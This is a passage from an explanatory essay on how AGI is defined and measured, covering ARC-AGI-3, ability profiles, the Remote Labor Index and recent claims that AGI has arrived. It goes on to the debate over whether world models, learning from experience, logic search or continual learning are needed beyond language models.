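ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra meets the efficiency requirement within these games, if efficiency means needing few moves. But the score doesn't account for computation or for what the model had learned beforehand, which Chollet's formula counts as prior knowledge. The run in which Astra scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. Human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

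The games also show little about the first half of the definition, since "any skill" covers far more than games with fixed rules and a definite end. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test of this type may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Astra's other results offer some evidence of this. Its score on the games rose eightfold, but TNW reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it the same score on a broad index of abilities as the model it replaced, and that it got worse on a set of economically important tasks.

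ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure breadth directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their test on a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of human intelligence tests. The theory divides thinking into broad abilities, and the test covers ten of them, each worth 10 points.

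| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The individual rows are more informative than the totals. Mathematics and reasoning improved greatly between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, but neither model could form lasting memories during use. A system with full marks for everything else and zero for this would score 90 per cent, even though its impairment would resemble severe amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a weakness, for example by using a very long prompt in place of memory.

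Goertzel's old objection that the result depends on the chosen weights also applies to giving each ability 10 points. A theory based on differences between people may also omit abilities that all people share. Nearly everyone can walk through a crowded room, so there is no reason to test for this in people, but a machine may be unable to do it.

### Paid work and easy tasks

The closest thing to Nilsson's employment test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real projects that paid freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

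These projects are harder to practise for than a puzzle with a fixed format, and a client doesn't care how much of the work is done by the model and how much by the harness. The standard is demanding in one respect, because one system has to compete with specialists in many professions, which no single freelancer could do. Even so, a system that succeeds with 2.5 per cent of projects is far from meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires an AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The index also leaves out all work that people cannot do remotely.

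In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on real office tasks from Epoch AI. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, but none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Chollet suggested in his 2024 article on o3 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, AGI had not arrived in March 2026, when ARC Prize released games that ordinary people could finish and the best model scored 0.5 per cent. But such tests are staying difficult for less time. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, whereas Astra, with the Provider Adapter, left little room for improvement on ARC-AGI-3 after about six months.

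### Who says that AGI has arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the claim in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, seven years before the date in Norvig's joke project plan at Google. Musser reports that they argued language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. The phrase reverses the older idea of an AI-complete problem, which takes general intelligence to solve. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he says language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

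This claim depends on a definition that requires breadth but sets no minimum level of performance. GPT-3's ability to switch between grammar, arithmetic and translation supports the claim. But the language models of 2023 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1. They could do many tasks without direct training, but only tasks that resembled something in their data, so the essay was premature under the learning definition.

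In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's model Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that such models run on, said that "AGI has arrived". Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test.

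The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. It could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Astra's many results on newer benchmarks were very uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

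The comparison also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose to be substantially different from one another. Marcus referred to these tasks in his reply to Huang. If a single system succeeded at eight or more, that would be strong evidence of generality. The single-system requirement matters because companies can easily combine the achievements of several systems. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem appeared within days of the two statements and made them seem more plausible. According to the AGI Society, however, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it.

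Brockman's and Huang's claims are therefore true only under a performance definition that heavily weights breadth and outstanding results in some fields and allows frequent failure in ordinary work. The charter of Brockman's company requires more, and Hong found that even Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Under ARC Prize's definition, Astra has shown human efficiency at one kind of new skill, but nobody has tested it on most others.

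Goertzel rejected the claim for a different reason, objecting that Astra still lacks a creative spark. He told Musser that when he used Astra, it did only things he could have done himself, but faster. Under a performance definition, this would be a strong argument for calling Astra an AGI, since Goertzel has an unusually wide range of skills.

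## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over whether a new design is still needed

Goertzel's complaint about Astra is one version of a wider objection. Several prominent researchers think that a language model will lack something essential no matter how much training, memory and software its developers add. They disagree about what is missing, so evidence for one proposal is rarely evidence for the others.

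### Predicting a state instead of a picture

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. His June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, includes a diagram of six connected modules, one each for perceiving, remembering, predicting the world, evaluating outcomes, choosing actions and adjusting the other modules to the task. Like Goertzel's plan for Novamente, it is a plan for a whole mind, although most of LeCun's modules would learn their contents from data.

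The most important module is the *world model*, which LeCun defines as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). An agent with such a model can simulate a plan before carrying it out.

A language model also predicts, but it predicts every token. LeCun thinks this works for text because the vocabulary is finite, so the model can give each possible next token a probability. He told Google's James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that nobody knows how to do the same for all possible video frames. Even a 10-by-10 grid of squares, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions.

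LeCun's stronger point is that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable. If a car approaches a junction beside a tree, the earlier frames don't determine how each leaf will move, but the leaves may cover more of the picture than the car does. Much of the training of a system that predicts every pixel will therefore go toward predicting leaves. The number of possibilities cannot be the whole problem, since there are also more possible paragraphs than anyone could list, and a language model handles this by writing one token at a time. According to LeCun, people have cut video into small squares and treated them as tokens, and it "doesn't work that well".

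LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It converts its input into a short list of numbers, called an abstract *state*, and predicts only the next state. He compares this with the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature and ignore the positions of individual molecules.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small version. One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a state. Another, the predictor, takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Training lowers the sum

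loss = (distance between predicted and actual next state)² + 0.1 × (penalty for badly spread states)

The second term is meant to prevent what researchers call *collapse*, in which the encoder gives every frame the same state. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. This penalty forces the states of different frames to spread out in the shape of a bell curve.

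To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions that lead there. In an invented example, a block's current state is (0, 0) and its goal state is (3, 1). The system tries three random series of pushes in its world model, which predicts that they will end at (1, 1), (3, 0) and (2, 4). The squared distances from the goal are 4, 1 and 10, so the system keeps the second series, tries variations of it, and repeats this until the plan stops improving. The same model works for any goal that a picture can show.

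Maes and colleagues' model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, without rewards or labels. It learned to push a block, move a cube with a simulated arm and find its way between two rooms. But its errors build up as it predicts further ahead, so it carries out only the first few actions of a plan, then replans from what it observes. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) also trained such a model to propose sensible actions. On tasks that involved touching objects, its success rate was 89.7 per cent, compared with 28.6 for earlier JEPAs. For goals 100 steps away, the rate rose from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent.

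The method also works on real robots, within limits. Meta's V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video, then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests with robot arms in two laboratories, on tasks the system had not been specifically trained to do. The system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. People had to supply a picture of each intermediate goal, such as the hand holding the cup, so the system did not have to divide the task into steps itself.

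LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its first three months, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its launch statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare among its intended uses. In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) found that companies in this field were still saying little about their products, and that even some of their partners and suppliers did not know exactly what the companies were building. The public evidence for LeCun's design therefore comes mostly from small research systems, all far less general than a language model.

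### LeCun's arguments against language models

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, but attributed this to the predictable sequences in those fields. He said that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict.

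Seven weeks later he was still arguing that a system trained only on written data can never reach human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He has often supported this view with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

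A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. By this byte count, a small child has seen as much data as the model trains on.

The calculation shows that text is a small part of what people can learn from, but not how much information a mind needs. Most of what the eye receives in one second repeats what it received in the second before, and people who are blind from birth become as intelligent as anyone else without any of it. The leading models also no longer train on text alone, so the claim in its strict form applies to few of them.

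Some of LeCun's more specific arguments have failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023 OpenAI's models could answer questions like this. He had assumed that a model can only learn facts that are written down, but the network that learned Othello had already recovered a board that did not appear in its training data.

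He also argued in 2023 that errors must multiply. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each token, and can't recover, then

P(a correct answer of *n* tokens) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37 per cent of the time and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. Models now write many thousands of tokens on a problem and still reach the right answer because, contrary to the formula's assumption, they can notice a mistake and go back, as R1-Zero learned to do. Error accumulation is a difficulty for any system that predicts step by step, and Maes and colleagues encountered it with their world model. Their remedy, looking again and replanning, is much like running a program, reading the error message and trying again.

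LeCun also objects that a pure language model does not search for a solution. He acknowledges that some systems now generate many candidate answers and select the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and wants systems to search among abstract states instead of tokens. Searching among abstract states may well be more efficient for moving a robot's arm, but generating and selecting candidates has been very successful for proofs and programs.

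His most interesting recent evidence is about efficiency. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text network to give similar states to two captions of the same scene, such as "A dog catches a frisbee" and "Brown retriever leaping in a park". Because the words differ, the network has to represent the scene they both describe. A language model instead trains on the beginning of a document and its continuation, which also share an author, a style and a choice of words.

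They then compared text networks with a network that had seen only images. For each of about a thousand captioned pictures, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. The caption-trained network, with 109 million parameters, shared an average of 1.84 of the ten with the image network. A language model with 72 billion parameters and over a hundred times as much training text shared 1.54. When both methods used the same collection of texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples as caption training to reach the same agreement.

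This is good evidence that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to learn how scenes resemble one another. But the small network cannot write a program or hold a conversation, and agreement with an image network does not test intelligence. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that next-token prediction is a kind of JEPA with poorly chosen pairs of inputs. If so, a laboratory could remove some of the inefficiency by changing the training data, without adopting the six modules proposed in 2022.

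### Whether a capable agent already has a world model

LeCun wants developers to build a world model into AI systems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that is good enough at varied tasks must already have learned a world model.

Their proof works by giving an agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot can grasp a slippery cup in 80 per cent of attempts. We give it ten attempts and two possible goals, "at most seven successes" and "more than seven". Before starting, it must press one of two buttons to show which goal it is pursuing. A competent robot picks "more than seven", which will happen 68 per cent of the time. If we raise the dividing line to eight, "more than eight" will happen only 38 per cent of the time, so the robot switches to the other button. We can work out from the point at which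 it switches that its chance of success is about 80 per cent, without looking inside it or watching it touch the cup.

By repeating this for every situation and action, an observer can recover the probability of each result, which is a world model in the sense of the theorem. The error is limited by

|estimate − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

Here *P* is the true probability, *n* is the number of sub-goals the agent can achieve in sequence, and *δ* measures its incompetence. An agent with *δ* = 0.2 succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible agent. For that agent, with *P* = 0.8, the estimate is within 0.20 of the truth if *n* is 11, and within about 0.06 if *n* is 101. An agent that can manage longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate world model.

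If *n* is 1, the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can pursue only immediate results, and do so perfectly, without any recoverable world model. An agent also need not have learned about very rare events.

The theorem applies only to environments that have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and rules that never change. Kitchens and offices do not meet these conditions exactly. The agent must also be competent at the required goals, and the theorem does not establish that any particular language model is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and shows that the proof works for less general agents too.

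The theorem supports LeCun's claim that general agents need world models. But it weakens his claim that they need a special design, because it applies to any sufficiently competent agent, whatever its architecture or training. If a language-model agent can complete long and varied tasks in some environment, it has learned how that environment responds to its actions. If it hasn't learned this, its failure at such tasks will show it, and inspecting its design can't settle the question in advance.

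The theorem guarantees only that an agent has learned the probabilities of what happens next. The agent could learn these without knowing any deeper rule, like the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law. It might then fail as soon as the environment changed, while a person who knew the rule would not.

### Learning from what happens

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, think the main problem is the source of the data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that systems that learn from people's writing are running out of good material and cannot go far beyond what people already know. For instance, a system trained on the expert opinion of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics as Newton did, and would need to run its own experiments to find out where Newton was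 wrong.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, such as a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices. When a language model is trained on human comparisons, a rater reads two exercise plans and chooses the one that looks better. The health assistant would instead propose a plan, track the user's sleep and heart rate over the following months, and learn from the results. It could discover that an odd-looking plan works, even though a rater would have rejected it. The user would still set the goal and could correct the assistant if it optimized for the wrong measurements.

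Silver and Sutton pointed to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It is a good example of learning beyond human data, but it started from a pretrained language model. Sutton's own view is more radical. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because it does not affect the world, and that imitating people is the wrong place to start.

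The results so far favour starting with imitation for anything as broad as language, since reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, but they also support Silver and Sutton's view that imitation is not enough. Laboratories have adopted much of their proposal by building practice environments, but they have not adopted the long stream of experience. A proof-checker can judge millions of attempts in a day, while the health assistant has to wait months to learn whether one plan helped one person, who may have changed jobs or had a baby in the meantime. Nobody has shown that a general system can learn well from feedback that slow.

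### Logic and program search

Goertzel still wants several kinds of thinking to work together. His current system, Hyperon, keeps the shared network of OpenCog but has a new programming language, MeTTa, in which programs are part of the network, so other programs can examine and rewrite them. Hyperon uses a language model to turn ordinary text into entries in the network and to suggest ideas. A logic system draws conclusions from the entries, and an evolutionary search creates new programs by varying and recombining the best ones it has found.

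The logic system works with uncertain statements. Suppose a shop knows that 90 per cent of one supplier's parcels arrive damaged and that customers return 80 per cent of damaged parcels. Over all suppliers, 20 per cent of parcels are damaged and customers return 30 per cent. To estimate how many of this supplier's parcels will come back, the system needs the return rate for undamaged parcels, which is (0.30 − 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.80 = 17.5 per cent. Its answer is then

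0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.175 ≈ 0.74

The calculation assumes that the supplier affects returns only through damage. A language model might produce the same figure, but the logic system will produce it every time, can list its steps, and lets anyone who doubts the assumption change it.

In 2023, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues described Hyperon's software, its theory and a plan for development. The theory of cognitive synergy predicts that the full combination will do better than a language model alone, but they reported no test in which it did. A first public version followed in 2024. Hyperon's parts can share one network and one language, which is an improvement on OpenCog, but this sharing has not been shown to produce general intelligence.

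DeepMind, a large laboratory, has provided better evidence for combining these methods. In May 2025 it presented AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores the results, and an evolutionary search keeps the best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with formal logic. These systems support Goertzel's belief that language models benefit from search and logic. But DeepMind connected the parts through ordinary program text and scores, without the common representation of knowledge that he has thought essential since 2007.

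### Learning after release

Peter Voss has complained for twenty years that AI stops learning when its makers stop training it. This is part of a wider research problem called continual learning. The system from Voss's company, Aigo, stores what it learns in a network of concepts that it can update during a conversation.

In June 2025, Patel used an analogy to explain why this matters. A child learns the saxophone by blowing, listening and adjusting. If the teacher instead sent each pupil away after the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next one, who had never touched a saxophone, no pupil would play well, however good the instructions became. Patel thought that people who use language models are in this teacher's position, because they can improve the prompt but the model does not improve with practice.

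If developers keep training a model while people use it, the new training damages what it learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a network with two parameters, *w*₁ and *w*₂, calculates *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both parameters equal to 1. It is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only *w*₁ affects this output, so training raises *w*₁ to 3. The new output is correct, but the network now outputs 4 for the old input. The values *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 would give both correct outputs, but training on the new example alone leaves *w*₂ at 1.

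Mixing old examples with the new ones solves the problem in this network, and developers do the same when they train a new model, but it takes a lot of computation if the system has to do it every day. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues instead gave a model a large store of memory entries and updated only the few entries that each new fact used much more than ordinary text did. When they taught the model new facts by adjusting all its parameters, its score on older questions fell by 89 per cent. With their method, the score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

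In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method that uses a model as its own teacher. In the example of the online shop whose free delivery depends on the total after discounts, one copy of the model has this policy in its prompt and another does not. The second copy answers a customer's question, and the first calculates the probability it would have given each token of that answer. Training then moves the second copy's probabilities towards the first's, until the second copy applies the policy without having it in the prompt. Because the model trains on its own answers, its parameters change less than if it imitated someone else's text, and it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues used this method to teach one model several skills in succession.

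Models can also produce their own training data. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to rewrite a passage as a list of its implications and then train on the list. Without access to the passages, it correctly answered 47 per cent of questions about them, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passages themselves. As it trained on more passages, however, its accuracy on questions about the earlier ones fell.

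These experiments show that a model can store new knowledge while losing little of the old, at least over a short series of lessons. Learning on the job, as an employee does, raises further problems. A person or the system must choose what is worth learning from a day of work, much of which went wrong for reasons nobody recorded. A shop's AI assistant could learn a false policy from a dishonest customer. A model that serves millions of people either needs a separate set of changes for each employer or risks mixing up their confidential information. Nobody has yet published a test in which a general model works at one job for a year and improves as much as a person would.

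The main reply is that a system may not need to change its parameters. Stored notes, long prompts and document search already carry knowledge from one day to the next, and the agent that Frieder describes worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by writing files. Developers also release new models every few months, trained partly on the previous model's failures. This reply is strong for facts and explicit rules but much weaker for skills that are hard to write down, such as editing a video to someone's taste. Patel (2026) used this example in late November 2026 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, where he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and called it a narrow intelligence.

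### People who left, and people who think the ideas are already here

Some of the researchers who built the present models now doubt that the same methods will be enough. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped build the GPT series, told Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main concern was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them with a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes the best in the world. Most people would expect a second student, who does nearly as well after 100 hours of practice, to have the better career.

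Jerry Tworek, who led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 and wrote that he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. His new company, Core Automation, reportedly aims to build models that learn continually and from far less data. His statement is evidence more about the priorities of a large laboratory with products to improve than about the limits of its models. Louis Castricato gave up his doctoral studies in his eighth year of research on language models to found a company that builds world models. He went further than Tworek, telling O'Brien that the field had "passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research" and that only applications were left.

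John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in 2024 and then became chief scientist of a new company, Thinking Machines. Its first product was a service for fine-tuning language models, so his moves don't suggest that he has lost confidence in them.

All these people have an interest in their own approach, and some needed to persuade investors that the big laboratories had missed something. Those who stayed have a similar interest. When Brockman told Kantrowitz that text models are "going to go to AGI", OpenAI was concentrating its resources on them, so he was unlikely to express doubts. He was also talking about models with memory, tools and a harness, so he and Sutskever may disagree less about what is needed next than about whether it counts as a new idea.

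Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar argument in 2025. He thought the fundamental ideas were in place, namely pretraining Transformers, post-training them and teaching them to reason, and predicted that people looking back from the 2030s would see no comparable breakthrough after these. The prediction is clear, but it will be hard to judge if people can always describe a later invention as an improvement in post-training.

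Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested one part of the question by comparing the public training data and network designs of each year from 2019 to 2026 to see which had improved pretraining more. Data explained more of the progress than design did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating it artificially. This suggests that models with a fixed design can keep improving for a long time, but it doesn't show what an untried design would do.

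Even if something new is necessary, existing laboratories could adopt it, as OpenAI adopted the Transformer. DeepSeek published its own method for training reasoning models four months after OpenAI first showed such a model. The code for *LeWorldModel* is public, and LeCun himself told Manyika that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas and that secrecy slows a company down. A laboratory that already has the computers, the data and a capable language model could add a better world model or a method of continual learning sooner than a new company could build everything else.

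Whether this makes a separate AGI project unnecessary depends on who will do the early work. A laboratory can copy a method only after somebody has shown that it is worth copying, and the departures suggest that commercial laboratories sometimes leave the early work to others. LeCun's six modules might also be harder to adopt than a training method, because they would replace the language model at the centre of the system, which each successful addition so far has kept in place.

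### What researchers said in a survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of expert opinion. Of the respondents, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom worked at universities. They chose to take part, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers, and few worked at the companies building the largest models. They may have known less about unpublished results than employees of those companies, but they also had less reason to be optimistic.

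The question is also ambiguous, because "scaling up current approaches" might mean only larger models and more data, or it might include reinforcement learning, tools and memory. Someone who expected AGI from a language model with one more invention could have answered "very unlikely". The result therefore does not show that three-quarters of researchers considered language models a dead end, though people have often read it that way. It also predates Astra by a year and a half.

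Small differences in wording can greatly change the results of such surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about two milestones that sound nearly the same. The combined forecast was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2116.

### Why Patel changed his mind

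Patel had been one of the best-known people arguing that the lack of continual learning would delay AGI. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thought that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

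He had changed his mind about how AI will gain the abilities it still lacks. He now thinks a system that is narrow but excellent at AI research could find them. He had not concluded that GPT-6 was close to a general intelligence, and less than two weeks later he said that current systems are worse than people at almost everything.

Models' progress in mathematics persuaded him that this could happen quickly. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Two years earlier he had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that know so much had not connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Models have since done so hundreds of times in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong.

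Patel argues that AI research suits persistent machines even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding as well as solved problems, whereas an AI laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change improves its models. It can measure that, for example by how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. Patel thinks persistent machines would find many such combinations.

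He also had evidence that AI was already speeding up the work. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

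One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing the right measure is most of the problem. A research program could improve a score for months without coming closer to a system that learns on the job, as happened when developers practised for ARC-AGI-2. Patel answered that learning methods tend to be more general than the purpose for which people develop them. He cited the Transformer and reasoning models. Researchers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and these models are now useful in many other fields. Both examples are real, but many other methods improved one score and never helped with anything else.

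If Patel is right, one of Norvig's useful tools, specialised for AI research, would lead to general intelligence even if it had to invent a completely new design to get there. That would be an unexpected end to the old argument between Norvig and Goertzel, because the people who want a new design and the people who trust the present laboratories could both be correct.

Others find the evidence less persuasive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion introduced by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a chance of around 20 per cent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent. Erdil nevertheless expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that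 fold laundry at roughly human speed. If language-model laboratories get robots to fold laundry at this speed with their present methods, LeCun's claim about the physical world will be much harder to defend.
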